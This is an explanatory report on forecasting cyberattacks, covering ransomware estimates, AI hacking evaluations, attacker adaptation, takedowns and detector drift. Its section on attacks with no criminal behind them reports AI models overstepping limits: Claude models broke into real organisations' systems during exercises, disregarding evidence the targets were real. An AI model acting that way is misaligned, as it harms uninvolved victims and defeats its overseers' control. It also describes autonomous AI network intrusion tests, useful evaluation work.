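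The British forecasting group Swift Centre used trained forecasters for *UK Ransomware forecasts* (2025), which estimated that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) would receive 341 ransomware reports in the year to August 2025, with an 80% chance of between 276 and 431. The previous two years had brought 297 and 317, so the forecast roughly continued the trend. The totals published in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK* (2025) cover all kinds of incident, so they can't be used to check the forecast.

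The same forecasters put the chance of a ransomware attack taking down critical infrastructure for at least a week within about four months at 13%, with individual estimates from 4% to 25%. Their estimates differed because they disagreed about which of a handful of past incidents to count. One forecaster counted four comparable attacks, or about one every two years, which implies roughly 17% for four months. Another counted six and arrived at 22.8%. Others thought both figures much too high because week-long outages are so rare.

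According to Constantin, the NCSC made a bolder forecast in November 2026 that attackers will "highly likely" use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure by 2028. On the scale British intelligence analysts use, "highly likely" means roughly 80–90%, so the forecast can be scored. But the headline of the agency's own announcement, *Cyber chief* (2026), describes Britain as facing such attacks within two years and gives no probability. To settle the forecast, investigators will also have to establish whether the attackers' software used AI. The NCSC's forecast doesn't contradict RAND's 4%, which covered about six months and excluded criminals, who carry out most ransomware attacks.

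Some researchers now use AI systems in place of human experts. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes a method in which a language model plays five cybersecurity experts with different skills, each estimating how much future AI would help attackers at a given step of an attack. The method makes it practical to produce thousands of estimates, but the five roles probably share the model's mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five people. One human expert reviewed the results for implausible values. That can catch absurd answers, but an estimate that an expert finds plausible can still be wrong, as the Ukraine forecasts showed.

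### Do firms' yearly predictions get scored?

Vu and colleagues' data allowed a rough check of the security companies' forecast about hacktivists in 2022. Such checks are possible only if forecasters specify what will change, by how much and according to whose figures.

The insurer QBE predicted that ransomware incidents would rise by 40% from 2025 to 2026, according to Insurance Times' *QBE predicts 40% rise in ransomware incidents by 2026*. This is more precise than most warnings, but the answer could depend on which incidents one counts. The NCSC's figures for all cyber incidents show how large the difference can be:

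| | Year to August 2025 | Year to August 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports received | 1,727 | 1,831 | +6% |
| Incidents that needed the agency's support | 429 | 337 | −21% |
| Nationally significant incidents | 204 | 80 | −61% |

A forecast of a small rise in attacks on Britain would have been right by the first row and wrong by the third. The third row is also hard to forecast from earlier years' figures. The figure for the year to August 2024 was 89, and a forecast that each year would match the one before would have been less than half the true number in 2025 and more than twice the true number in 2026.

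Scoring a forecast also requires someone to publish the same statistic again. Several White Hat questions became impossible to settle because companies stopped releasing the figures, including Emsisoft's on types of ransomware, Microsoft's on the price of ransomware kits and Proofpoint's on successful phishing. A firm that publishes both a prediction and the only data that could test it can leave the prediction unscored by changing what it reports the next year.

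## Do models of human hackers still work when AI does the hacking?

The forecasting models described so far learned from attacks by people, who have limited skills, work limited hours, prefer familiar tools and need time to write an attack for a newly published flaw. According to NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), AI is unlikely to change attackers' goals fundamentally, but it is highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. If so, forecasts of whom hackers want to attack should hold up better than forecasts that depend on how much work an attack takes, because the latter assume these human limits.

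### What AI systems can do on a practice network

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models, builds simulated company networks for them to attack. The hardest of these networks, Zero Energy, took five months to build. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models compromised it without human help in every completed run, 11 for the older model and 12 for the newer. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every time.

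AISI planted a weak route for the models to find in its earlier networks, but not in Zero Energy. The Astra models tested hypotheses and built some of their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

AISI ran the models without the safeguards that OpenAI uses to limit help with hacking, so the results don't describe the public versions. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists other conditions. The network had automated defences but no staff watching it. It was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems, real users or internet access. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended. They had no passwords, but in effect they started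 with a foothold much like the one on the Calder dispatcher's laptop. The test therefore can't show how often the models would get in from outside, or whether Calder's night shift would catch them. AISI calls the result a floor because the models may be able to do more than this network required.

Real software and hardware are still harder. The security company Irregular reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model solved 63% of the challenges rated easy, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, but none of the "elite" ones.

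### Is skill still scarce?

The model of the work-averse attacker assumes that writing a new exploit takes a lot of work. *FORGE*, a system of agents running on AI models from 2025, triggered 67.8% of 603 published flaws at a cost of $1.50 each. It succeeded about as often on flaws with low EPSS scores as on those with high ones. Attackers may therefore be ignoring many low-scoring flaws because nobody has bothered to write an exploit, which is a poor reason to expect them to keep doing so.

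But *FORGE* attacked small test applications that it had built around the flawed software and designed to make the flaw easy to reach. It built a working application for 70.3% of the flaws and triggered 96.5% of those, so the overall rate mostly measures how often it could build the application. Triggering a flaw was also the lowest of three levels of success, well short of controlling a company's server.

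Attackers don't necessarily need the best model either. The consulting firm Booz Allen ranked 18 models on hacking, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th, 67 points behind the leader. It rivalled the leader after the firm connected it to software that supplies hacking tools and keeps a model on task, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*.

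The NCSC says criminals are combining frameworks written for authorised security testing with cheap models that anyone can download, or with illegally resold access to other models. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the agency has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The NCSC also says these frameworks exploit no new weaknesses and contain no tools that a typical attacker couldn't already get. So far, AI has mostly reduced the work that ordinary hacking takes. At least one case suggests it will next reduce the need for rarer skills too. Google has identified an attacker with an exploit, which it believes was developed with AI, for an unpatched flaw. The attacker planned to use it widely, and Google thinks it may have prevented that.

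### Night work and familiar tools

AI may help to show why attackers launch most ransomware outside business hours, which is unclear from Sophos' figures. If attackers choose the night because fewer people are watching, they will start their AI systems at night too. If the pattern comes from time zones and the attackers' working day, it should fade as software takes over more of the hacking.

Some AI attacks still take hours. If an intruder set GPT-6.2 Astra on a network like Zero Energy when the office closed at 6pm, a typical run would finish at about 9.30 the next morning. The NCSC says current frameworks are noisy and easy to detect, so a night shift would have many hours to notice the attack, though future frameworks may be stealthier.

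Even before AI frameworks, human attackers changed tools more readily than some models assume. Cobalt Strike Beacon, a commercial testing tool that criminals also use, appeared in more than a quarter of the investigations by Google's incident response firm Mandiant in 2021 but only 2% in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. AI frameworks may speed up this turnover. The NCSC names six and expects them to come and go. A forecast that attackers will look for exposed passwords and unpatched software should stay accurate for longer than a forecast of which tool will appear next month.

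### The time between publication and attack

Google measures the average time between the release of a patch for a flaw and the first attack that uses the flaw. Help Net Security reports that this was 63 days in 2018, −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025. A negative figure means that attacks began, on average, before the patch was released.

The average can be negative even when attackers exploit most flaws after the repair. Suppose they attack four flaws 40 days before the repair and six flaws 15 days after it. The average is (4 × −40 + 6 × 15) ÷ 10 = −7 days, although owners had time to repair most of the flaws. Recent averages may also be too low, because a flaw published in 2025 that nobody attacks until 2027 isn't yet counted in the 2025 average.

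Nearly all of the fall came before 2025, so AI agents like the current ones can't explain it. In *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026) writes that Mandiant doesn't consider 2025 the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI. Google counted 90 flaws in 2025 that attackers used before a fix existed, compared with 78 in 2024, and the total has stayed between 60 and 100 for five years, according to TechInformed. If AI had been finding many such flaws for attackers, the 2025 count should have been well above that range.

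In May 2025 the NCSC forecast in *UK critical systems at increased risk from 'digital divide'* that AI would "almost certainly" further shorten the time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation. The average has fallen since, but that can't confirm that AI is the cause. A better test would check whether the delay is shrinking for flaws first attacked after a patch was published, since an AI system can work from the patch. EPSS, which scores only published flaws, would have less time to collect evidence if attacks followed within hours.

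### Have criminals any reason to change?

Will Lyne and Jamie MacColl argue in *Beyond the Hype*, published in August 2026 by the British defence think tank RUSI, that AI has not yet remade cybercrime. They think criminals innovate when they lose a source of income, and that new technology alone gives them little reason to. Poorly defended victims are plentiful, so a gang whose phishing emails still work will keep sending them.

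Lyne and MacColl's main evidence is the history of ransomware. When it took off in the late 2010s, the software was much like the banking malware that criminals had used for nearly a decade, but the business had changed. Gangs turned from individuals to organisations that could pay more, divided the work among specialists and collected ransoms in cryptocurrency. Access to victims doesn't hold gangs back now, either. When the group Cl0p used one flaw to take data relating to more than a thousand victims, it apparently struggled to manage them all. Lyne and MacColl also point out that a person still chose the targets and oversaw the attacks in JADEPUFFER, a recent case of ransomware run by AI agents.

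Mandiant's data offer some support. In 2022, criminals who broke into networks typically took more than eight hours to hand over access to a second group, such as a ransomware gang. By 2025 the handover took 22 seconds, because they had started installing the second group's software during the break-in. This closer cooperation made forecasts based on the old interval useless, and Kutscher doesn't attribute the change to AI.

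Lyne and MacColl's argument is weakest where it assumes that innovation is slow and risky. That is true of inventing a method but much less true of downloading a framework. They thought widespread use of AI agents was unlikely unless existing methods became much less profitable. Three months later the NCSC reported a marked rise in their use, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use Artex, the most prominent framework. That counts against their forecast about adoption, unless ransom income had fallen in the meantime. Their larger claim holds up better, because the NCSC found that the attacks relied on the same old weaknesses.

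The rise in AI-assisted attacks doesn't show that attacks have increased overall, because a gang that swaps its old tools for Artex adds to the AI-assisted count but not to the total. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that there was no rise in attacks in September to match the record rate of software repairs. In early November, experts still hadn't seen a matching rise in exploitation.

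Investigators could decide between the two views by recording each incident's date of entry, the group responsible, the victim's size and any signs of AI agents, then comparing these records with estimates of each group's ransom income. If Lyne and MacColl are right, the groups whose income fell should adopt AI first. If groups adopt AI because it is cheap, prosperous groups should adopt it just as early, and attacks should spread to firms once too small to be worth attacking. Investigators should also record blocked attempts. Attacks that leave more traces are easier to detect, so a log of detected attacks would exaggerate the increase now, and would show a false decline if the frameworks became harder to detect.

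Such data could test a forecast by Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive. He warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months, but gave no probability or number (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The agency's count of nationally significant incidents has already risen by 115 in a single year, so one reasonable definition of "unprecedented" would be a larger rise in the year to August 2027.

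### Attacks with no criminal behind them

RUSI's argument is about people who want money. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems, though nobody wanted anything from the victims. The models were doing security exercises in which they had to retrieve secret information from a fictional target. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. The incidents involved four models and seven runs, each with 10 to 34 hours of active work.

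Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned task, no coordination between models and no attempt to avoid oversight. It did find that the models pursued the task recklessly and disregarded evidence that the systems were real. One company became a target because its name resembled the fictional company's.

Forecasts of victims use factors such as revenue, industry and political conflict, none of which would have singled out that company. Measurements of how badly networks are run might have helped a little. Models from Google, OpenAI and Meta also reached real systems in tests over the summer, and Martin reports that most of the intrusions relied on basic methods such as using exposed login details. But the number of these incidents depends on how often AI companies run these tests and how well they isolate them, and records of past crime don't contain that information.

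They are also very rare. Anthropic searched about 481 million records of model activity and found no other case as severe. Calder can leave them out of next month's forecast, but an AI company has to include them in its own.

### Running the same attacker a hundred times

Researchers can observe a human intrusion only once, but Anthropic was able to restart its models from various points in the records of the incidents. One model had stopped its attack when it realised that the systems were real, but it carried on in most of the reruns, which made the original result less reassuring. The researchers could also change one thing at a time. When they added clues that an attack was unauthorised, Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often.

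Calder could use the same method to replace the invented probabilities in its table of an intruder's moves. It would build a copy of its network, repeatedly start an AI attacker on the copied laptop and count where it went. OpenAI offers approved security users a less restricted version of GPT-6.2 Astra. At about $168 a run, 100 runs would cost roughly $17,000. If the attacker went to the file server first in 60 of them, the true rate would probably be between 50% and 70%. The technicians could then protect the administrator's password and run the attacker again to get a new table, which they couldn't do with records of past intruders.

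This would forecast only what that model would do with those tools and instructions on that copy of the network. The Booz Allen result shows how much changing the tools alone can matter. A human intruder might take a different route through the network, and cognitive models built to predict human intruders may fit an AI system badly.

There is good evidence that results repeat under the same conditions. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on Zero Energy, so its true success rate there is very probably above 78%. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish an easier AISI network, but AISI reported that it did so in only 3 of 10 attempts, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

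Predicting how models will behave outside the test is much harder. Anthropic's checks before release had not led it to expect behaviour as serious as that in the four incidents. It has since built a simulated version of the worst incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models about 30%. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the 30% implies for real systems.

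Forecasts of how fast these abilities will grow have been too low. AISI tracks the length of task that models can reliably complete on their own, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised this to every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Over a year, the first rate gives 2.8-fold growth and the second gives 5.9-fold. Newer models then exceeded the faster trend. AISI had also expected Zero Energy to remain difficult for much longer than it did.

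Human ratings of difficulty are also an unreliable guide to what AI can do. In Irregular's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 17% of the hard challenges and 14% of the easy ones, so a forecaster who assumed that AI would master easy attacks first could prepare for the wrong ones.

Tests of the leading models could still give warning of what criminals will soon be able to run on their own computers. AISI found in 2025 that models anyone can download were six to ten months behind the leading ones on hacking tests, and it has since measured smaller gaps. It cautions that these gaps don't predict whether downloadable models will match the leading models' most recent jumps. AISI could find out by running each new downloadable model on Zero Energy and recording when one first succeeds. If the gap is still six to ten months, the first success should come between about May and September 2027.

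## Why do forecasts of hacking fail?

Some forecasts fail because of flawed data or testing. Victims keep attacks secret, most warnings are false alarms because attacks are rare, and a researcher who tries hundreds of signals will find one that fits by chance. A forecast without these faults can still fail because hackers, police forces and software makers keep changing what they do after the model is trained.

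### When a forecast changes the attacks

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a forecast performative if it changes what it forecasts. In the paper's example, a bank judges a borrower risky and charges him more interest, which makes him more likely to default.

Forecasts of hacking mostly make the predicted attack less likely, because people use them to prevent it. Suppose a model warns 100 hauliers, 10 of which would suffer an incident if nobody reacted. Half of the firms take precautions, which always work. About five incidents follow, so the model's measured precision is 5% instead of 10%. If researchers retrain the model on that record, it will underestimate the risk by half. They could correct this if they knew which firms had acted, but that information is rarely in news reports of incidents.

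Forecasts can fail because attackers react to what defenders do with them. Suppose 10,000 computers have flaw A and 8,000 have flaw B. A gang has time to exploit one flaw a month and picks whichever leaves it more computers to attack. It has always used A, so the model forecasts A. If defenders respond by fixing A on 5,000 computers, the gang will switch to B and the forecast will be wrong.

1. Defenders can repair 5,000 computers a month. They trust the forecast and repair flaw A on 5,000 of them.
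2. The gang now finds 5,000 computers with flaw A and 8,000 with flaw B, so it switches to B.

| How defenders use their repairs | Flaw A left | Flaw B left | Computers the gang can attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repairs | 10,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| All on A, as forecast | 5,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Half on each, with no forecast | 7,500 | 5,500 | 7,500 |
| 3,500 on A and 1,500 on B | 6,500 | 6,500 | 6,500 |

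Following the forecast was better than doing nothing but worse than splitting the repairs evenly. As in the night shift's choice between the backups and the payroll server, the best split makes both targets equally attractive to the attacker.

Retraining doesn't help here. If the model learns from the latest month, it forecasts B, the defenders repair B on another 5,000 computers, and the gang goes back to A. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining settles on a stable model if the measure of error is well behaved and a small change in the model changes events only slightly. The gang's behaviour violates the second condition, because a few repairs can make it switch flaws.

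Jiang, Oo and colleagues (2025), in *When Replay Misranks Vulnerability Patching Rules*, simulated a more elaborate contest, with eight flaws and an attacker who knows how the defenders choose their repairs. They compared choosing repairs by a model's forecast of exploitation with choosing them by a simple score for how much damage each flaw could do. On a record of past attacks, the forecast did better by 2.6% of the losses under the existing policy. Once the attacker could respond, it did worse by 11.9%. The model's chance of ranking two flaws correctly was 0.653 when defenders repaired by the damage score and 0.568 when they repaired by the forecast.

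Multiplying the forecast by the damage score kept a gain of 1.1%. Retraining on the latest round alone made the losses fluctuate. Pooling several rounds reduced the fluctuations, but after ten rounds the forecast beat the damage score only where exploits were expensive to write. AI may make expensive exploits rarer. Jiang and colleagues cite an OpenAI audit of Linux in which developing a working exploit cost $359 on average. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026), AI attackers won 115 of the 117 rounds in which an AI defender had changed the code. In at least one of those rounds, the attacker read the repair and found another way in.

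Hackers' reaction also depends on how many defenders behave alike. In another comparison, Jiang and colleagues found that the better repair rule became the worse one once the attacker believed that about 43% of defenders had adopted it. If Calder alone follows a forecast, hackers have no reason to notice. The simulation uses invented costs, and the researchers say it can't show how often such reversals happen in practice.

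### How often do attackers switch?

There is good evidence that attackers switch methods when a defence spreads. For years, many malicious emails carried Office documents with macros, which are small programs inside the file. Microsoft then decided to turn macros off by default. According to the email security company Proofpoint (2022), attackers' use of attachments with macros fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022.

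Over the same period, campaigns using LNK files, which are Windows shortcuts, rose by 1,675%, though perhaps from a small number, according to Security Boulevard's *Threat Actors Circumvent Microsoft Efforts to Block Macros* (2022). At least ten of the attackers that Proofpoint tracks started using LNK files after February 2022. But the group behind the malicious program Emotet caused a spike in macros that March.

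A forecaster who knew of Microsoft's plans could have predicted the decline in macros, but would have found it harder to predict which kind of file would replace them. A model trained on 2021 emails would not have predicted either change.

These attackers reacted to a defence, but nobody seems to have shown that attackers react to a published forecast. Hackers can read EPSS scores as easily as Calder can. Researchers could test whether they react to the scores by comparing flaws just above and just below a threshold that many companies use, such as 0.088. If hackers avoid the flaws that defenders rush to repair, new attacks should be rarer just above the threshold.

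### When the police step in

Police action can break a pattern overnight. Researchers have measured this for booters, the attack-for-hire websites. Collier, Thomas and colleagues, in *Booting the Booters* (2019), counted attacks using decoy computers that booters unwittingly used to bounce traffic at their victims. They fitted a model to the weekly totals from June 2016 to April 2019:

log(expected attacks) = constant + 0.010 × week number + month effect + police effect

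The model also allowed for Easter, because booters are busier in school holidays. Its trend had attacks growing by about 1% a week, or 68% a year. In December 2018 the FBI seized 15 booter domains and announced three arrests. The estimated police effect was then −0.393, and since e^−0.393 is 0.675, attacks ran about a third below their expected level. A forecaster who had only extended the trend would have predicted nearly 50% more attacks than took place.

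| Event | Change in attacks worldwide | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| HackForums closes its booter section, October 2016 | −30% | 13 weeks |
| Court sentences a man over the booter vDOS, December 2017 | −24% | 3 weeks |
| Police take down Webstresser, April 2018 | −21% | 3 weeks |
| Court sentences a creator of the Mirai attack software, and other actions, October 2018 | −40% | 8 weeks |
| FBI seizures and arrests, December 2018 | −32% | 10 weeks |

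The researchers first looked for periods when attacks fell well below the trend and then matched them to events. This probably makes the effects look larger and more certain than if the researchers had fixed the dates and durations in advance. The method also leaves out events that no drop followed. In April 2017 a British court sentenced the operator of Titaniumstresser, a booter reportedly used for 1.7 million attacks, and attack totals showed no significant dip.

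Takedowns could increase attacks as well as reduce them. Attacks on the Netherlands rose by 146% for four weeks after the Webstresser takedown, probably in revenge against the Dutch police who led it.

Advertising may have worked as well as arrests. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency paid for Google adverts warning people who searched for booters that denial-of-service attacks are illegal. Attacks on Britain stopped growing, while attacks on the United States grew faster than before. In August, British attacks spiked and began to rise again. The comparison is fairly persuasive because the adverts appeared only in Britain, but it covers just two countries.

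A larger operation began in December 2022, when the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to the biggest booters. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) found in *Assessing the Aftermath* that over half of the sites came back, typically within a day, though their new addresses drew 80–90% fewer visitors. Attacks worldwide fell by 20–40%. When police seized 13 more domains in May 2023, all of those booters returned, typically within two days, and attacks barely changed. The overall effect on attack numbers lasted about six weeks at most. Some of the researchers had helped the police monitor and rank the sites, so they had no obvious reason to play down the results.

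The number of attacks usually recovers within two or three months of a police raid, but forecasters still need to know when the raid will happen. Police often choose the weeks before Christmas, when more people use booters, as they did in 2018, 2022 and 2024. A model trained on those years could attribute the drop in attacks to hackers' seasonal habits and forecast a quiet January even in a year without a raid.

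Forecasts can also fail when the measurements stop tracking the attacks. From March 2019, the attack totals that booters published kept growing, while the decoys recorded little growth. Collier and colleagues think booters had switched to methods that don't bounce traffic off other computers. A model trained only on the decoy data would have missed that growth.

### How shuffled dates hide drift

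The best measurements of concept drift come from programs that detect malicious phone apps. These programs don't forecast attacks, but researchers can test them on hundreds of thousands of dated samples.

Researchers usually test a program that detects malicious apps by dividing the samples at random into ten parts, training the program on nine and testing it on the tenth, then repeating this until they have tested it on every part. The training data therefore include apps that are newer than some of the test apps. Malicious apps come in families of near-copies, so a program can recognise an app from March 2015 because it was trained on a near-copy from June 2015, which would not yet exist in real use.

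Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, measured the difference using 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, 10% of them malicious. For the time-ordered test, they trained two published programs, DREBIN and MaMaDroid, on apps from 2014 and tested them on the later ones. *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (2026) compares the two kinds of test for programs that detect attacks on electricity networks:

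| Program | F1 score, shuffled dates | F1 score, tested on later data |
|---|---|---|
| DREBIN (Android) | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| MaMaDroid (Android) | 0.83 | 0.32 |
| Neural network that uses recent history (electricity) | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| Gradient-boosted decision trees (electricity) | 0.95 | 0.89 |

Testing on shuffled data can lead a buyer to choose the wrong product. The neural network looked best on shuffled data, but the decision trees did better on later data. One time-ordered test isn't enough either. In the electricity study, another model averaged 0.88 across eight cut-off dates but scored 0.80 on a single split.

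Pendlebury and colleagues set three rules for a sound test of a malware detector. All training data must be older than the test data. The malicious and harmless samples must come from the same period, or the detector may learn to tell old apps from new ones. The test data must contain a realistic share of malicious samples. When malicious samples made up 90% of both the training and test data, the detector MaMaDroid scored 0.96 even on later apps, so an unrealistic mix can hide drift completely.

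In *McNdroid*, Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026) trained six kinds of model on apps from 2013 and tested them on apps from up to 12 years later. The models judged apps by their code and requested permissions, and had F1 scores of about 0.90 for 2014, 0.42 for 2016–17 and 0.32 for 2018–25. No company would use a 2013 model in 2025, so the researchers also ran a more realistic test, in which they retrained a model with up to 400 newly labelled apps a month. Retraining recovered much of the loss but not all of it, with scores of 0.96, 0.87 and 0.71 for the same periods.

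Hackers may not be the only cause of the drift. Harmless apps changed more than malicious ones, presumably because ordinary developers adopt new Android features. The 2013 models also still had an AUC of about 0.82 for 2018–25, so they could rank apps much better than their F1 scores suggest. Resetting the alarm threshold might therefore recover some of the loss without retraining.

A program that doesn't learn from old samples may stay accurate for longer. In *Moirae* (2026), a group of AI agents judged whether apps were malicious without training on old samples, and their accuracy stayed between about 87% and 92% on apps from 2017 to 2021. A conventional program's accuracy fell from 92% to 62%. But if the AI models behind the agents were trained on text written after 2021, that text may have described the malicious apps in the test. Testing the agents on apps newer than the AI models would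 show whether this affected the results.

### A few attacks cause most of the damage

A forecast can get the number of attacks right and still be badly wrong about the cost. Losses from hacking tend to be heavy-tailed, meaning that very large losses are rare but account for much of the total. A common model is the Pareto distribution:

P(loss > *x*) = (*m* ÷ *x*)^α

Here *m* is the smallest loss, and a lower α makes extreme losses more likely. With invented values of *m* = $10,000 and α = 1.2, half of all incidents cost less than $18,000, but the average loss is $60,000, and the most expensive 1% of incidents account for 46% of total losses.

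Suppose Calder's insurer has records of 100 incidents. On average, one incident in 100 costs more than $464,000, but there is a 37% chance that none of the recorded ones did. In that case, the average cost in its records will typically be about $32,500, little more than half the true average. The insurer will probably set its prices too low, and they will look right until a huge claim arrives. With 600 incidents a year among its clients, it should expect a loss of at least $21.5 million, the cost of 360 average incidents, about once every 17 years.

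The White House put the worldwide damage from NotPetya, a destructive program released in Ukraine in 2017, at about $10 billion. The shipping company Maersk, which wasn't the intended target, estimated its losses at up to $300 million. An average of Maersk's losses in earlier years would not have indicated that a loss this large was possible.

An insurer can protect itself by limiting each payout. With a limit of $1 million, the average claim in this example falls to about $40,000, and the insurer can estimate it much more reliably from the records. But clients then bear any loss above the limit, and the largest losses remain just as hard to predict. These limits also help less when one flaw hits many clients at once, as in Cl0p's mass theft of data.

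### Can hackers fake the signals?

McCallam and colleagues describe two ways to mislead a model. An attacker can corrupt the data it learns from. For example, an intruder could send small, harmless amounts of data from Calder's network for weeks, so that the monitoring software learns to treat the traffic as normal before he steals anything. An attacker can also craft an input that a trained model will misjudge, perhaps to set off false alarms.

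The news-reading model built by Fesenko and colleagues looks vulnerable to the second method, because it reads so few passages that five well-aimed articles could supply everything it retrieves for one of its questions. The 10,000 most popular websites published only 1–5% of the articles but supplied 20–40% of the retrieved passages. The rest came from less popular sites, where planting a story is probably easier, so excluding those sites would help. However, a hacker would have to guess which stories raise or lower the score, unless he could test them on the model.

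There seems to be no public record of hackers steering a forecast with planted posts or news. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because a successful attempt would look like an ordinary forecasting mistake.

People have put misleading signals into data that forecasters use, for reasons other than fooling forecasters. Some booters exaggerated the number of attacks they had carried out, presumably to impress customers, and one started its counter at 150,000. The National Crime Agency also ran fake booter sites to make customers distrust the market, and its officers replied to HackForums members who asked for hacking tools. A model that counted booters or forum posts would have included the agency's.

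The best protection against faked data is a second source that the faker doesn't control. Collier and colleagues compared the booters' totals with their own decoy data and found a moderate correlation of 0.47, with large drops at the same times. They also excluded a booter whose totals were regularly multiples of 1,000.

### What better data and testing could fix

Testing models in date order would remove the inflated scores. It would also show how quickly a model loses accuracy, and so how often to retrain it, though it can't stop drift. Some researchers will need new data first. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) points out that most security datasets lack usable dates, and that a single snapshot can't reveal drift however researchers divide it.

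Better records would also help. If companies logged what they did after each warning, researchers could tell a prevented attack from a false alarm. If researchers marked the dates of police operations in their data, a model would be less likely to misclassify the effects of a raid as a change in hackers' habits. Checking signals against independent sources would expose many fakes.

Forecasts of hacking fail partly because a gang can wait for the forecast before deciding what to do. Police also keep their next raid secret, so forecasters cannot account for it. Data on the largest losses accumulate too slowly, because the software and the gangs change between one such loss and the next.

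Past data also can't reveal a kind of attack that nobody has used. McCallam and colleagues think models can follow known techniques as they spread, but that standard machine learning can't predict the form of new ones, because attackers design them to look different. They suggest combining such models with threat modelling, such as attack graphs. Calder's technicians could draw an attack graph without any record of past attacks, but it would show only which attacks are possible, not how likely they are.
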